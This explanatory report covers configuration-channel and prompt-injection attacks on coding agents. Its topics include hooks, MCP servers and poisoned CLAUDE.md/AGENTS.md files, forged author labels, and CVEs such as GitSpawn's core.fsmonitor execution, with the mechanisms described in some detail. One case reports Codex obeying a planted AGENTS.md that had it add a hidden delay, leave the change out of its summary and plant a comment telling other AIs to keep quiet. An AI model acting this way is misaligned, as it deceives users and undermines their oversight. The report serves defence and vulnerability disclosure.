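# Trust boundaries and configuration-channel attacks on AI agents

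## What counts as configuration for an AI agent, and who can write it?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, running commands, fetching web pages and calling outside services. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, do this inside a programmer's project folder. Like most developer tools, they read their settings from files. Many of those files are in the project folder, so everyone who downloads the code gets them too.

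A configuration-channel attack works by controlling a file or setting that the agent trusts by design. The attacker doesn't need to trick the model or exploit a bug in it, because the agent does the harm by following its configuration. In security engineering, a trust boundary is the line at which a system must check input from a less trusted party before a more trusted part acts on it. For a coding agent, that line has to run through an ordinary project folder, where source code, documentation and configuration are stored together.

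### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the agent harness, does everything else, including opening files, loading settings, assembling the model's input, starting tools and carrying out actions. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui et al., 2026) examines 12 harnesses and describes the cycle they share. The harness sends the model its current context, which is all the text gathered so far. The model replies, often with a request to use a tool. The harness checks the request, may ask the user for approval, runs the tool, adds the output to the context and sends the updated context back to the model.

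When an agent deletes a file, the model writes a request and the harness deletes the file. A configuration source is any file, variable or registry entry that the harness reads to determine what to send the model, what the agent may do, or which programs to start.

### Kinds of configuration source

Claude Code is the main example here because nearly all of its configuration sources are publicly documented. The table shows where a project can keep each kind of configuration.

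| Source | Location in a project | What it controls | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and permissions | `.claude/settings.json` | Which tools and commands need the user's approval, which model to use, and much else | The harness |
| MCP server declarations | `.mcp.json` | Which outside tool providers the agent connects to | The harness; the model then reads the tools' descriptions |
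| Hooks | `.claude/settings.json`, plugins, skill files | Commands that run automatically at set moments | The harness |
| Environment variables | A block inside the settings file | Named values that the harness and the programs it starts look up | The harness and those programs |
| Instruction files | `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/rules/` | Standing guidance, such as coding conventions | The model |
| Skills | `.claude/skills/` | Guidance, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task | Mostly the model |
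| Git's own settings | `.git/config` | How Git behaves, including helper programs it runs | Git |

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. An MCP server can be a remote service or a local program, and declaring a local one in a file tells the harness to start that program on the user's machine. Git, the version-control system most programmers use to track and share changes, predates coding agents and has its own configuration, which an agent inherits whenever it calls Git.

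Many projects use these kinds of configuration. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,660 public repositories (project folders under Git) that contained at least two kinds of agent component. Skills appeared in 1,988 of them, MCP configuration in 1,063, definitions of subagents (helper agents with their own instructions) in 773, and hooks or settings in 533. The search favoured repositories that advertise agent tooling, so these are not rates for software projects in general.

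### Executed or read

The harness executes some configuration, while the model only reads the rest as text. How these attacks work, and which defences can work against them, depends almost entirely on whether the configuration is executed or read.

Permission rules are executed configuration. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that the rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Hooks are also executed configuration, and Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* recommends them because they always run and do not depend on the model choosing to run them. An attacker's hook that copies out passwords therefore runs as reliably as a team's hook that blocks dangerous deletions. Safety training cannot stop the attacker's hook, because the model does not decide whether it runs.

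Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the instructions in `CLAUDE.md` as context rather than enforced configuration. The model tries to follow them, but strict compliance is not guaranteed, especially when they are vague or contradict each other. An attacker who writes to such a file has a good chance of influencing the agent, but the model may still refuse.

Several sources of configuration are hard to classify as either content or execution. A skill is mostly prose for the model, but according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a skill file can also define hooks, which stay active for the rest of the session once someone invokes the skill. Kapner and colleagues note that a skill can also approve tools in advance. An MCP declaration starts a process, which then supplies tool descriptions for the model to read. Environment variables are the hardest to classify. They look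 like inert data, but `PATH`, for example, lists the folders the system searches for a program, so whoever sets it can decide which copy of the program runs. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) argues that a blocklist of dangerous names will always be incomplete because any program can give its own meaning to any variable.

### Scopes: which file wins

The same setting can appear in several places at once, so a harness needs a rule for conflicts. A setting's scope is the level at which it applies: one session, one project, one user or a whole organisation. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives the order for Claude Code, highest first:

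1. managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its members' machines;
2. settings passed on the command line, for one session;
3. the user's private file for one project;
4. the project's shared file;
5. the user's own file for all projects.

The bottom two places are a shared file that arrives with somebody else's project and, below it, the preferences a user has set for every project. This order follows the normal convention in developer tools, where specific settings override general ones. The user can override the shared file with a private one, but only if they know there is something to override.

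Not every setting follows the order. Lists merge, so a project can add entries to the list of pre-approved commands without removing anyone else's. A prohibition at any level overrides a permission, so a user's rule against a command overrides a project's rule allowing it. Some values have no effect when a project sets them. Since version 2.1.257, for example, a project file can no longer turn on the mode that skips permission prompts altogether, which any settings file could do before. Environment variables set in the user's own shell are outside the ranking, and whether the variable or the settings file takes precedence in Claude Code varies case by case.

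Li and colleagues also rank scopes, but they rank them by reach, which reverses the order to user above project and project above session. Text planted in a session disappears when the agent restarts, text in a project file comes back whenever someone opens that project, and text in the user's home folder can affect every project the user opens. An attacker may want to override other configuration or to spread, and no single scope is best for both.

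### Message roles: how much authority text carries

A second ranking applies to configuration that the model reads. The harness labels each piece of input with a message role, and model developers train their models to give some roles priority when instructions conflict. OpenAI uses five roles, from most to least authority: system (the basic rules), developer (the instructions of whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool (whatever a tool returned, such as the text of a web page). Anthropic and Google use similar schemes with four roles.

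The model sees a text's role label but can't independently check who wrote the text, so it relies on the harness to assign roles, and harnesses do this inconsistently. Claude Code delivers `CLAUDE.md` as a user message. Gemini CLI, in the version Li and colleagues studied, normally put a project's instruction file in the highest role. Seven of the 12 harnesses put the names and descriptions of skills in the highest role, but in Gemini CLI the body of the same skill was put in the lowest role once the agent opened it.

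Even Git history can act as configuration. Claude Code version 2.1.88 ran several Git commands at launch and placed the results in system-level context, including the five most recent commit messages (the short notes that programmers attach to their changes). A stranger's commit message could therefore carry more authority than the user's own request. Anthropic's documentation now refers to features as recent as version 2.1.292, so the placement may have changed.

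### What happens when someone opens a project

Order matters here, because a check protects only against what comes after it. In Claude Code, startup runs roughly like this:

1. **The user opens the folder.** The harness reads the user's own settings, which did not come from the project.
2. **Git queries run in the background.** The harness asks Git about the state of the project. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* showed that Claude Code once did this before asking for trust. Git's local settings can name a helper program for detecting changed files, so a hostile folder could have its own program run at this point. Anthropic now documents that at least one such query, a check on the private settings file, waits until the user has trusted the folder.
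3. **The trust prompt appears.** The user makes a one-time decision to trust the folder. Unattended runs never show the prompt.
4. **Project settings take effect.** Pre-approved commands wait for trust. Rules that forbid a command or require a prompt do not wait, since they can only restrict.
5. **Hooks and servers start.** Session-start hooks run, and the harness launches any MCP servers that have the necessary approval.
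6. **The harness gathers instruction files.** It collects `CLAUDE.md` from the working folder and every folder above it, along with the descriptions of available skills.
7. **The user sends a first message.** Only now does the model receive the assembled context and begin its work on the task.

In *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust*, Crosley reconstructed a similar order for the steps from user settings to hooks by observing the program's behaviour in April 2026. The sequence changes between versions, and some steps may overlap. Even so, steps 2 to 5 can run programs before the model reads any of the project. Datadog Security Labs confirmed this for both Claude Code and Codex in tests where code from a trusted project ran without a model response or approval of a shell command.

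Claude Code continues to load configuration after step 7. It watches its settings files and applies most edits to the running session, including changes to permissions and hooks. It also loads instruction files from subfolders as the model reads other files there.

Other products set different rules for what needs approval. Codex asks for a separate review of each project hook, but Datadog found that it started a project's local MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. Claude Code has a separate approval step for project MCP servers but no equivalent review for hooks. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI does not load the project's environment file, connect to MCP servers or load custom commands in an untrusted folder. JetBrains tells users of its agent Junie to define hooks in their own configuration or in a file they name at launch, neither of which takes effect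 merely because someone opens a project. Aider, an open-source agent, is more permissive than these. Mindgard's *When Configuration Becomes Code* showed that a configuration file in the project could make Aider run commands at startup without approval. Mindgard reported this in December 2025 and knew of no fix when it published in May 2026.

Even the names of configuration files differ between agents. Many agents read `AGENTS.md`, but Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md` and ignores `AGENTS.md` unless someone links the two. Specialists also get such differences wrong. Kapner and colleagues' scanner and the separate program that audited it both wrongly treated one kind of Claude Code permission as allowing arbitrary commands, and correcting the mistake removed 62 findings.

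### Why teams share configuration

Teams have good reasons to keep agent configuration in their projects. Anthropic advises them to commit the settings file to Git so that everyone who copies the project gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. A shared instruction file saves each member from explaining the build commands and house style to the agent, and makes a new colleague's agent useful on the first day. Shared hooks can run the tests after every edit. Some shared settings are also security measures, such as a rule that keeps the agent out of files containing passwords.

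Crosley points out that people want agents to be useful in unfamiliar projects without any setup, but that means letting those projects configure the agent.

### Who can write a project file

The project's owner and every collaborator with permission to commit can write any of these files. In a company's private project, this group may be a few known people. In a public project, it may include strangers who have earned commit access over time, and anyone who has stolen one of their accounts.

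Anyone can be a **pull-request author** on a typical public project, because a pull request is only a proposed change that the maintainers accept or reject. A reviewer who uses an agent often loads the proposed version onto their own machine. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who hides an instruction file deep in the folder tree of a pull request. Gemini CLI searched subfolders at launch and loaded the file, so the attacker's text was in the agent's context during the review, and rejecting the pull request afterwards would not have undone that.

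Whoever writes a **dependency**, a package of outside code that the project uses, can put a `CLAUDE.md` instruction file inside it. If the package sits in a subfolder and Claude Code reads files there, it also loads that file, which nobody on the team wrote and quite possibly nobody has looked at.

**Whoever sent the folder** can also write configuration, such as a recruiter with a coding exercise or a vendor with a sample application. Which configuration files they can include depends on how they send the folder. Git does not copy a project's `.git/config` during an ordinary clone, but a compressed archive of the whole folder can include that file.

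The **agent itself** can also write configuration. Docker's *Workspace trust*, written for agents that run in isolated environments, lists what an agent can change in a shared project folder: build files, Git hooks, editor settings, and the scripts that run automated tests. Docker advises reviewing those changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

A harness cannot easily tell these writers apart, because a file's name and location do not establish who wrote it. For example, Claude Code's private settings file normally belongs to the user, so the commands it pre-approves need no trust decision. But an attacker could commit a file with the same name to a project. Claude Code therefore checks whether the project's Git repository tracks the file and, if so, treats its contents as the project's rather than the user's.

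## How does taking over a configuration source differ from prompt injection?

If a harness mistakes an attacker's settings file for the user's own, it gives the attacker the user's authority, however the file is worded. In prompt injection, the attacker tries to get that authority through wording alone, by placing instructions in material the model should treat as data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes these as "instructions placed in external content" to make the model do something the user did not ask for. The indirect form matters most for agents. In this form, the attacker leaves the text in a web page, an email or a code comment for an agent to read.

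Prompt injection succeeds when the model mishandles its input, but a configuration-channel attack can succeed even when every part of the system works as designed.

The security firm Zealynx has a glossary entry for a similar term, *Configuration-Channel Injection*, which covers configuration values that reach a privileged operation, such as starting a program, "without sanitisation". But a configuration-channel attack can also use values that would pass any check of their form. For example, a hook that runs a script from the project folder looks the same whether the script runs tests or copies passwords.

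### One theft, three ways

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a public project. An attacker wants the cloud service access key stored on the programmer's machine.

The attacker could leave a comment on the project's public bug report. The comment looks like advice on reproducing the bug, but one line is an instruction to include the key in a diagnostic upload. The agent fetches the report with a tool, and the harness passes the comments to the model as a tool result. If the model treats that line as part of its task, it requests a command that sends the key away. The harness checks the command against the permission rules and may ask the programmer to approve it. The theft fails if the model ignores the line, a rule blocks the command, or the programmer rejects it.

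The attacker could put the same line in the project's instruction file, presented as a setup step for every contributor, if they had write access to the project or a careless maintainer accepted their pull request. The harness loads the file, and the model reads the line alongside the real build commands and house style. The permission check and the approval prompt still apply, but the attacker no longer needs the model to mistake data for instructions, because the file is meant to contain instructions.

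The attacker could instead put a program in the project and change a settings file so that the program starts with each session, either as a hook or as a local MCP server. The programmer opens the folder, trusts it, and approves the server if the product requires separate approval. The harness then starts the program, which runs with the programmer's access to the machine, reads the key and sends it to the attacker. The model takes no part in this and may still fix the bug correctly.

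| | Line in an issue comment | Line in the instruction file | Setting that names a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | An account that can post comments | A file that the harness loads as guidance | A file that the harness loads as settings |
| The model's part | Reads the line and acts on it | Reads the line and acts on it | None |
| Authority of the content | None by default | Whatever the user grants to the project's guidance | The user's own access to the machine |
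| Is obeying an error by the model's rules? | Yes, unless the user asked the agent to follow the comment | No for routine guidance, yes for a recognisably harmful step | The rules do not apply |
| What a filter on model input could detect | An instruction where there should be data | One harmful instruction among legitimate ones | Nothing |

### When obeying is an error

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. An OpenAI model that sends off the key because of an instruction in an issue comment therefore violates the spec.

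However, the user can implicitly delegate authority to such material. For example, OpenAI expects an assistant implementing a feature to follow the instructions in AGENTS and README files. It also ranks sources by how much the user probably knows about them, so an `AGENTS.md` file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

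This delegation has limits. The model should follow instructions that are clearly intended and low-risk, ignore those unrelated to the task, and ask the user when an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page. An attacker has added steps to the page that turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask, even though the user told it to follow the page.

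An attacker who controls an instruction file has to disguise the harm, but not the fact that the text is an instruction. An explicit instruction to upload a cloud key should fail, but an instruction to run the project's setup script, which then uploads the key, may look clearly intended and low-risk.

This version of the rules dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the rule on untrusted data.

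Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude gives weight to, from conversational inputs, such as documents, search results and tool results. The principals are Anthropic, the operator who builds an application, and the user. Claude should treat instructions in conversational inputs as information rather than commands. A project's `CLAUDE.md` fits both categories because it is a document, possibly written by a stranger, that Claude Code delivers as a user message, the same role as the programmer's own requests. Delivery also matters under OpenAI's rules, which give unquoted text in a user message the user's authority but give the same text returned by a tool only the authority the user has delegated to it.

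Taking over a configuration source is also harder to filter than prompt injection. A sentence telling an AI agent to run a command is suspicious in a bug report but normal in an instruction file, so a filter would have to judge whether each such instruction is harmful. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no detector that did this reliably for README files. If a setting starts the attacker's program directly, a filter on the model's input has no text to inspect.

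### Three classes of attack

Configuration-channel attacks fall into three classes according to what the model does.

**Model-free attacks** use configuration that the harness, or another program such as Git, executes. Attackers can use hooks, local MCP servers or environment variables, and switching to a safer model does not protect against these attacks.

**Poisoned-instruction attacks** use configuration that the model reads and is meant to follow, mainly instruction files and skills. Whether they succeed depends on the model and on how the attacker words the text.

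**Mixed attacks** start with prompt injection and end with changed configuration. In the example, the comment on the bug report might instruct the agent to add a program to the project's settings, without mentioning the key. This looks like a minor edit and sends no secret anywhere. The harness starts the program in the next session, or sooner if the product applies changed settings while it runs, as Claude Code mostly does. From then on, the attack is model-free. It needed only one mistake by the model, and switching to a model that would not have made that mistake does not remove the setting.

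An attacker can combine configuration takeover with prompt injection. For example, a hostile MCP server can steal the key as soon as the harness starts the server, and can also give the model misleading tool descriptions.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority on somebody else's behalf a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about one at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write files in SYSX because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

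Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was supposed to write statistics under its own permission and debugging output under the user's, but it had no way to tell the operating system which permission it was using. Checking file names would not have helped much, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

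Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises whoever holds it to use that file. A user who wanted output in the billing file would have to give the compiler a capability for it, and knowing the file's name would not be enough.

Mixed attacks fit Hardy's story closely, because a stranger who cannot edit the settings file gets an agent that can edit it to do so for them. Ordinary prompt injection fits too. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends viewing it as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", because language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions. SQL injection is an older attack in which text entered into a form becomes part of a database command, and programmers know how to prevent it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing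 AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely.

Poisoned instructions fit the confused deputy problem less closely. The agent does combine the user's access to the machine with another party's directions. But Tymshare never meant ordinary users to direct writes to its billing file, whereas people who use coding agents generally do want the project's guidance to direct the agent. It's unclear how far that permission extends. It surely covers build commands and surely excludes sending the programmer's cloud key elsewhere, but a setup script that nobody has read may or may not be covered.

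Model-free attacks mostly work like Trojan horses, which exploit the authority people lend a program when they run it. Hardy mentions this in passing as the "companion problem" of the confused deputy. A programmer who trusts a hostile folder, and thereby lets its hook run, has in effect started a Trojan horse. The harness is not a confused deputy in this case, because it gives the program the access it was designed to give. But when an attack runs before the trust prompt, as in Sonar's demonstration with Git settings, the harness uses the programmer's authority at the project's direction before the programmer has agreed to anything. That makes it a confused deputy in something close to Hardy's sense.

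The remedy for a confused deputy is to give the program a reliable way to act under the right party's authority. Protecting users from a Trojan horse instead requires a way for them to run a program without giving it all their authority.

### Forged labels

Agents also rely on labels inside their data, such as the name of a comment's author. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can forge these labels without controlling any configuration.

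In one test, a programmer tells a coding agent to apply a bug fix, but only one recommended by a project maintainer. GitHub, the site that hosts the project, supplies each commenter's name and role, and commenters cannot alter them, so the attacker posts a comment whose text imitates the format of the tool's output. This single comment looks to the model like two, the second written by a maintainer. The model then requests the command that the fictitious maintainer recommends.

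This attack worked against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. By default, all three ask for approval before running shell commands, but the explanation accompanying the request repeated the false attribution, so a user would probably approve the command. In a related attack, a pull request's description contained a fake record of a code review, and the agents merged the malicious code without examining it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

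The forgery does not have to be exact. Conventional software would parse the imitation as part of the comment, because the tool flags the attacker's quotation marks as ordinary text. A language model has no strict rule for where one field ends and the next begins. When Choi and colleagues tried the technique on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 41.8% of tests with the flagged quotation marks and in 38.8% with dollar signs in their place.

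Their notation helps to compare the attacks. Let *I* be the model's instructions, *T* the trusted data, such as author names, and *U* the untrusted data, such as the text of comments. The attacker adds some text *A* to *U*. When ordinary prompt injection succeeds, the model responds almost as if *A* were part of its instructions:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*))

When agent data injection succeeds, the model responds almost as if *A* were trusted data:

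LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

When an instruction file is poisoned, the harness itself puts *A* among the instructions, so the model receives exactly LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*)) rather than an approximation of it. A model-free attack involves no model call, so this notation doesn't apply.

Defences built for prompt injection did badly against forged labels. Choi and colleagues tested an agent running GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on simulated office tasks such as handling email and bank payments. Without added defences, 0.2% of 935 conventional injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 forgeries. An input filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, detected 326 of the conventional injections and none of the forgeries. Another defence, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, missed 94 of the 108 forgeries because the agent was still doing the requested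 task, but with false information.

Adding random codes to data field names, so that an attacker cannot predict them, lowered the success rate to 28.7% with little loss of usefulness. Only the strictest version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped every forgery, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Newer models may resist better, but near-immunity to one kind of hostile text did not carry over to the other.

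Agent data injection is an edge case between the two attacks. As in prompt injection, the attacker controls only ordinary data, and the harness assigns it the correct role. But the attacker tries to make the agent misidentify who is speaking. When an attacker controls an instruction file, the harness automatically attributes the attacker's text to the wrong source. Agent data injection also differs from context privilege escalation, in which the harness itself moves untrusted text into a more trusted role.

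### Is a poisoned instruction file a prompt injection?

Many security writers would call taking over a configuration source a form of prompt injection. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, includes configuration files among the places where an attacker can plant text, along with logs and error messages. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats README files, `AGENTS.md`, skills and tool output alike as untrusted. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) draws more of a distinction. It relates its attack to indirect prompt injection but also describes a "Markdown-based configuration channel" specific to modern agents.

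There is a good case for the broader usage, which counts taking over a configuration source as prompt injection. The attacker wrote the text, the model read it, and the harm came from what the model did next. The user may never have opened the file, so it's easy to regard it as external content in OpenAI's sense. The model can't check who wrote it, either. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) classes rules files in a project as a form of indirect prompt injection. It draws on research finding that models infer the source of an instruction from its style and position rather than from role labels. If that is right, the harness's code separates configuration from data much more clearly than the model does.

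One argument for distinguishing the two attacks is that taking over a configuration source gives the attacker more control. Choi and colleagues adopt the usual threat model for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker cannot alter the system prompt or the user's prompt. Someone who writes a file that Claude Code delivers as a user message, or that Gemini CLI placed in the highest role, has more control than that. Kao and colleagues call documents that agents are designed to follow "a qualitatively different attack surface" from web pages and other unstructured input.

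Poisoned instructions can reasonably be called either prompt injection or configuration takeover, but "prompt injection" is the wrong name for model-free attacks, since the attacker's program can run without any prompt. Using the term for both can also mislead people choosing defences. A team that wants protection from prompt injection will look for a model that ignores instructions in data, and GPT-5.2's 0.2% would look like a near-solution. That figure is weak evidence about an `AGENTS.md` file, because OpenAI expects its models to follow such files, and it is no evidence about a hook, which can run without the model.

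The name can also affect who is expected to fix the problem. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack on Codex that the company reported to OpenAI in July 2025. A malicious library wrote its own `AGENTS.md` while running as part of the project's build. Codex followed the file, added a five-minute delay to the user's program and left the change out of its summary. As the file directed, it also added a code comment to stop other AI systems from mentioning the delay.

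NVIDIA called this an injection, though it accepted that Codex trusts the file "by design". In August 2025 OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA considered this a fair assessment because the attacker's code was already running. Calling the case prompt injection suggests that OpenAI should train its model to resist such text, whereas calling it a configuration-channel attack draws attention to the library's ability to write `AGENTS.md`. The code comment was a prompt injection under either description, because a model that summarises code has no reason to follow instructions in it.

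## How can a project's settings run an attacker's program without the model?

In NVIDIA's test, Codex still had to read the planted `AGENTS.md` and follow it. An attack that bypasses the model needs only a project file that names a program, and software that starts whatever program the file names.

The attacker gets the same access to the machine whether the program runs before the trust prompt or after the user has trusted the folder. Vendors usually fix the first case, in which the user had no chance to refuse, but tend to call the second expected behaviour.

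### Project settings that took effect before the trust prompt

Claude Code is supposed to apply a project's settings and start its servers only after the trust prompt. Researchers have found several settings that took effect before the prompt, and Anthropic has fixed the three best-known cases.

CVE-2025-59536 let a project start its own MCP server without the user's approval. Claude Code normally asked users before starting a server declared in a project's `.mcp.json`, but two settings in the project's own `.claude/settings.json` could approve those servers in advance. Teams could use these settings to give new colleagues their tools without any setup. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) declared a fake server whose start command opened the calculator. The calculator appeared immediately, on top of a trust prompt they had not yet answered. Claude Code now waits for the user's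 approval even if the project's settings approve the server in advance.

CVE-2026-21852 leaked the user's credentials without running a program. Claude Code sends model requests to a web address, normally Anthropic's, and an environment variable can change that address. A project could set this variable in its settings file. Donenfeld and Vanunu used it to redirect requests to a monitoring tool on their own machine, and saw several arrive before they had responded to the trust prompt. Each request contained their full API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer. Claude Code now sends nothing until the user has trusted the folder.

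CVE-2026-33068 let a project's settings bypass the trust prompt. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, and it used to read the project's settings to choose a mode before deciding whether to ask for trust. If a project selected the permissive mode, Claude Code opened the folder without asking the user to trust it, then let the agent act without asking for permission. The flaw did not start a program by itself, but it removed checks that might have stopped one. Anthropic first corrected the order, and Claude Code later stopped letting project files select that mode.

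| Flaw | What a project could do without the user's consent | Severity (out of 10) | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Start a program as an MCP server | 8.7 | September 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Redirect requests that contained the user's API key | 5.3 | Version 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Skip the trust prompt | 7.7 | Version 2.1.53 |

The first two scores come from ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) and the third from OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026). HackerNoon (2026) lists the version that fixes the key leak.

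The score of 5.3 probably understates what a thief could do with the key, which might well expose more than a program running on one programmer's laptop. Members of a team can share a workspace on Anthropic's platform, and any key to the workspace gives access to everyone's files. The platform blocked downloads of files that customers had uploaded but allowed downloads of files that Claude had generated, so Donenfeld and Vanunu asked Claude for an exact copy of an uploaded file and downloaded the copy.

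Sonar found two more settings that took effect before the trust prompt. One names a script that supplies the API key, and the other is a hook. Anthropic had fixed both by version 2.0.71, in December 2025.

An attacker could also make Claude Code treat a malicious project as one the user had already trusted. Git lets a programmer keep several working folders for one repository, and a small file in each extra folder points back to the shared data. OSV's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) reports that Claude Code used this file when it looked up past trust decisions. An attacker who knew or guessed the location of a folder the victim had trusted could point the file there. The flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83.

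The same Git feature made Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that a cloned project could run any command before Cursor's command-line agent asked the user to trust the project. The command ran outside the sandbox, a restricted environment for the agent's commands, even when the user had switched it on. Cursor fixed this three days after the security firm Manifold Security reported it in July 2026. It then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

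### GitSpawn: a program named in Git's settings

Anthropic designed Claude Code's settings and can decide when each of them takes effect. It has no such control over Git's.

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight findings in seven coding agents under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains the mechanism, which Sonar had already demonstrated in Claude Code. The `core.fsmonitor` setting in `.git/config` names a helper program for detecting changed files, and Git starts that program during routine operations such as a status check. Coding agents run these checks in the background to find out the project's current branch and what has changed.

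The agent's permission system checks only the commands that the model requests. Here the harness starts Git, and Git starts the attacker's program, so the permission system doesn't check it. For the same reason, the program runs outside the sandbox with all of the user's access, as OpenAI acknowledges in its record for Codex, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026).

The attacker's program ran at different times in different agents. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent it ran before the user accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code it ran before the user logged in. Grok Build started it at the first keystroke. In goose, an open-source agent, the user first had to ask for a code review, but Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72718* confirms that the program ran before goose contacted a model.

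The vendors' responses varied too. The table combines The Hacker News' list of versions with the account of vendor responses in paddo's *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026). "Open" means the attack still worked when Manifold retested it on 1 September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, startup queries | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
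| Claude Code, cloud review command | Closed the report as a duplicate | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | Published three CVEs | Fixed in 0.131.0 (command line) and in the desktop apps |
| Cursor | Closed the report as a duplicate, published no advisory | Fixed |
| goose | Acknowledged the report | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Closed the report as a duplicate | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Did not assess the report after six contacts | Open in 0.21.0 |
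| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Accepted the report | Open in 0.22.3 |

Five of Manifold's reports were marked as duplicates, so other people had found the same flaws independently. The report to xAI duplicated one that the company had already closed as merely informative.

### Why an archive carries the attack and a clone does not

Git keeps a project's history and settings in the `.git` folder. An ordinary clone copies the files and history but creates a new `.git/config` on the receiving machine, and downloading later changes doesn't copy the sender's settings either. An attacker also can't commit a `.git` folder as ordinary content, because Git refuses to store one inside a project.

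A zip file has none of these protections because it copies `.git` like any other folder. Shared drives, synchronised folders and USB sticks do the same. GitSpawn works in fewer situations than the flaws in Claude Code's own settings, because `.claude/settings.json` is an ordinary project file that is copied when someone clones the repository. But people receive projects as archives from clients and colleagues, and paddo points out that these are the sort of project they give to an agent.

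Steven had already described the same setting in March 2022, in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, and shown that it worked against several code editors. He also found a way to include hostile settings in a cloned project. Git won't store a folder called `.git` inside a project, but it will store the contents of a bare repository (one without a working copy of the files, normally kept on a server) in an ordinary subfolder, including its settings. Anyone who then ran a Git command in that subfolder would start the attacker's program.

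Git's developers responded to this second route in October 2022 by adding `safe.bareRepository`, which users can set to make Git refuse to work with bare repositories it finds inside a project. The protection is off by default, and it has no effect on GitSpawn because the hostile settings are in the project's main `.git` folder, where Git normally looks for settings.

grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* demonstrates this with a simple experiment. The company, which sells a security tool for coding agents, prepared a folder whose Git settings named a harmless command and asked Git for the project's status in three ways. The command ran under Git's default settings, and it ran again with the 2022 protection switched on. It did not run when grith told Git to ignore `core.fsmonitor` for that one call.

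Git's security team told Steven in 2021 that it had no plans to change how Git treats dangerous settings in a project's own configuration. He and the team both regard such settings as a feature, and consider software vulnerable if it runs Git on an untrusted folder without asking. Some of the vendors he contacted disagreed, saying that checking a project's status should never be dangerous and that Git should make it safe. Both sides have a point, but an agent developer can control only whether the agent asks before running Git on an untrusted folder.

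### Waiting for trust or removing the dangerous settings

An agent can protect itself from Git's settings in two ways. It can wait until the user has trusted the folder before it runs Git, or it can run Git earlier and override the settings that name programs. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors adopted the first approach in December 2021. The fish command shell, which shows a project's status in its prompt, instead overrides `core.fsmonitor`.

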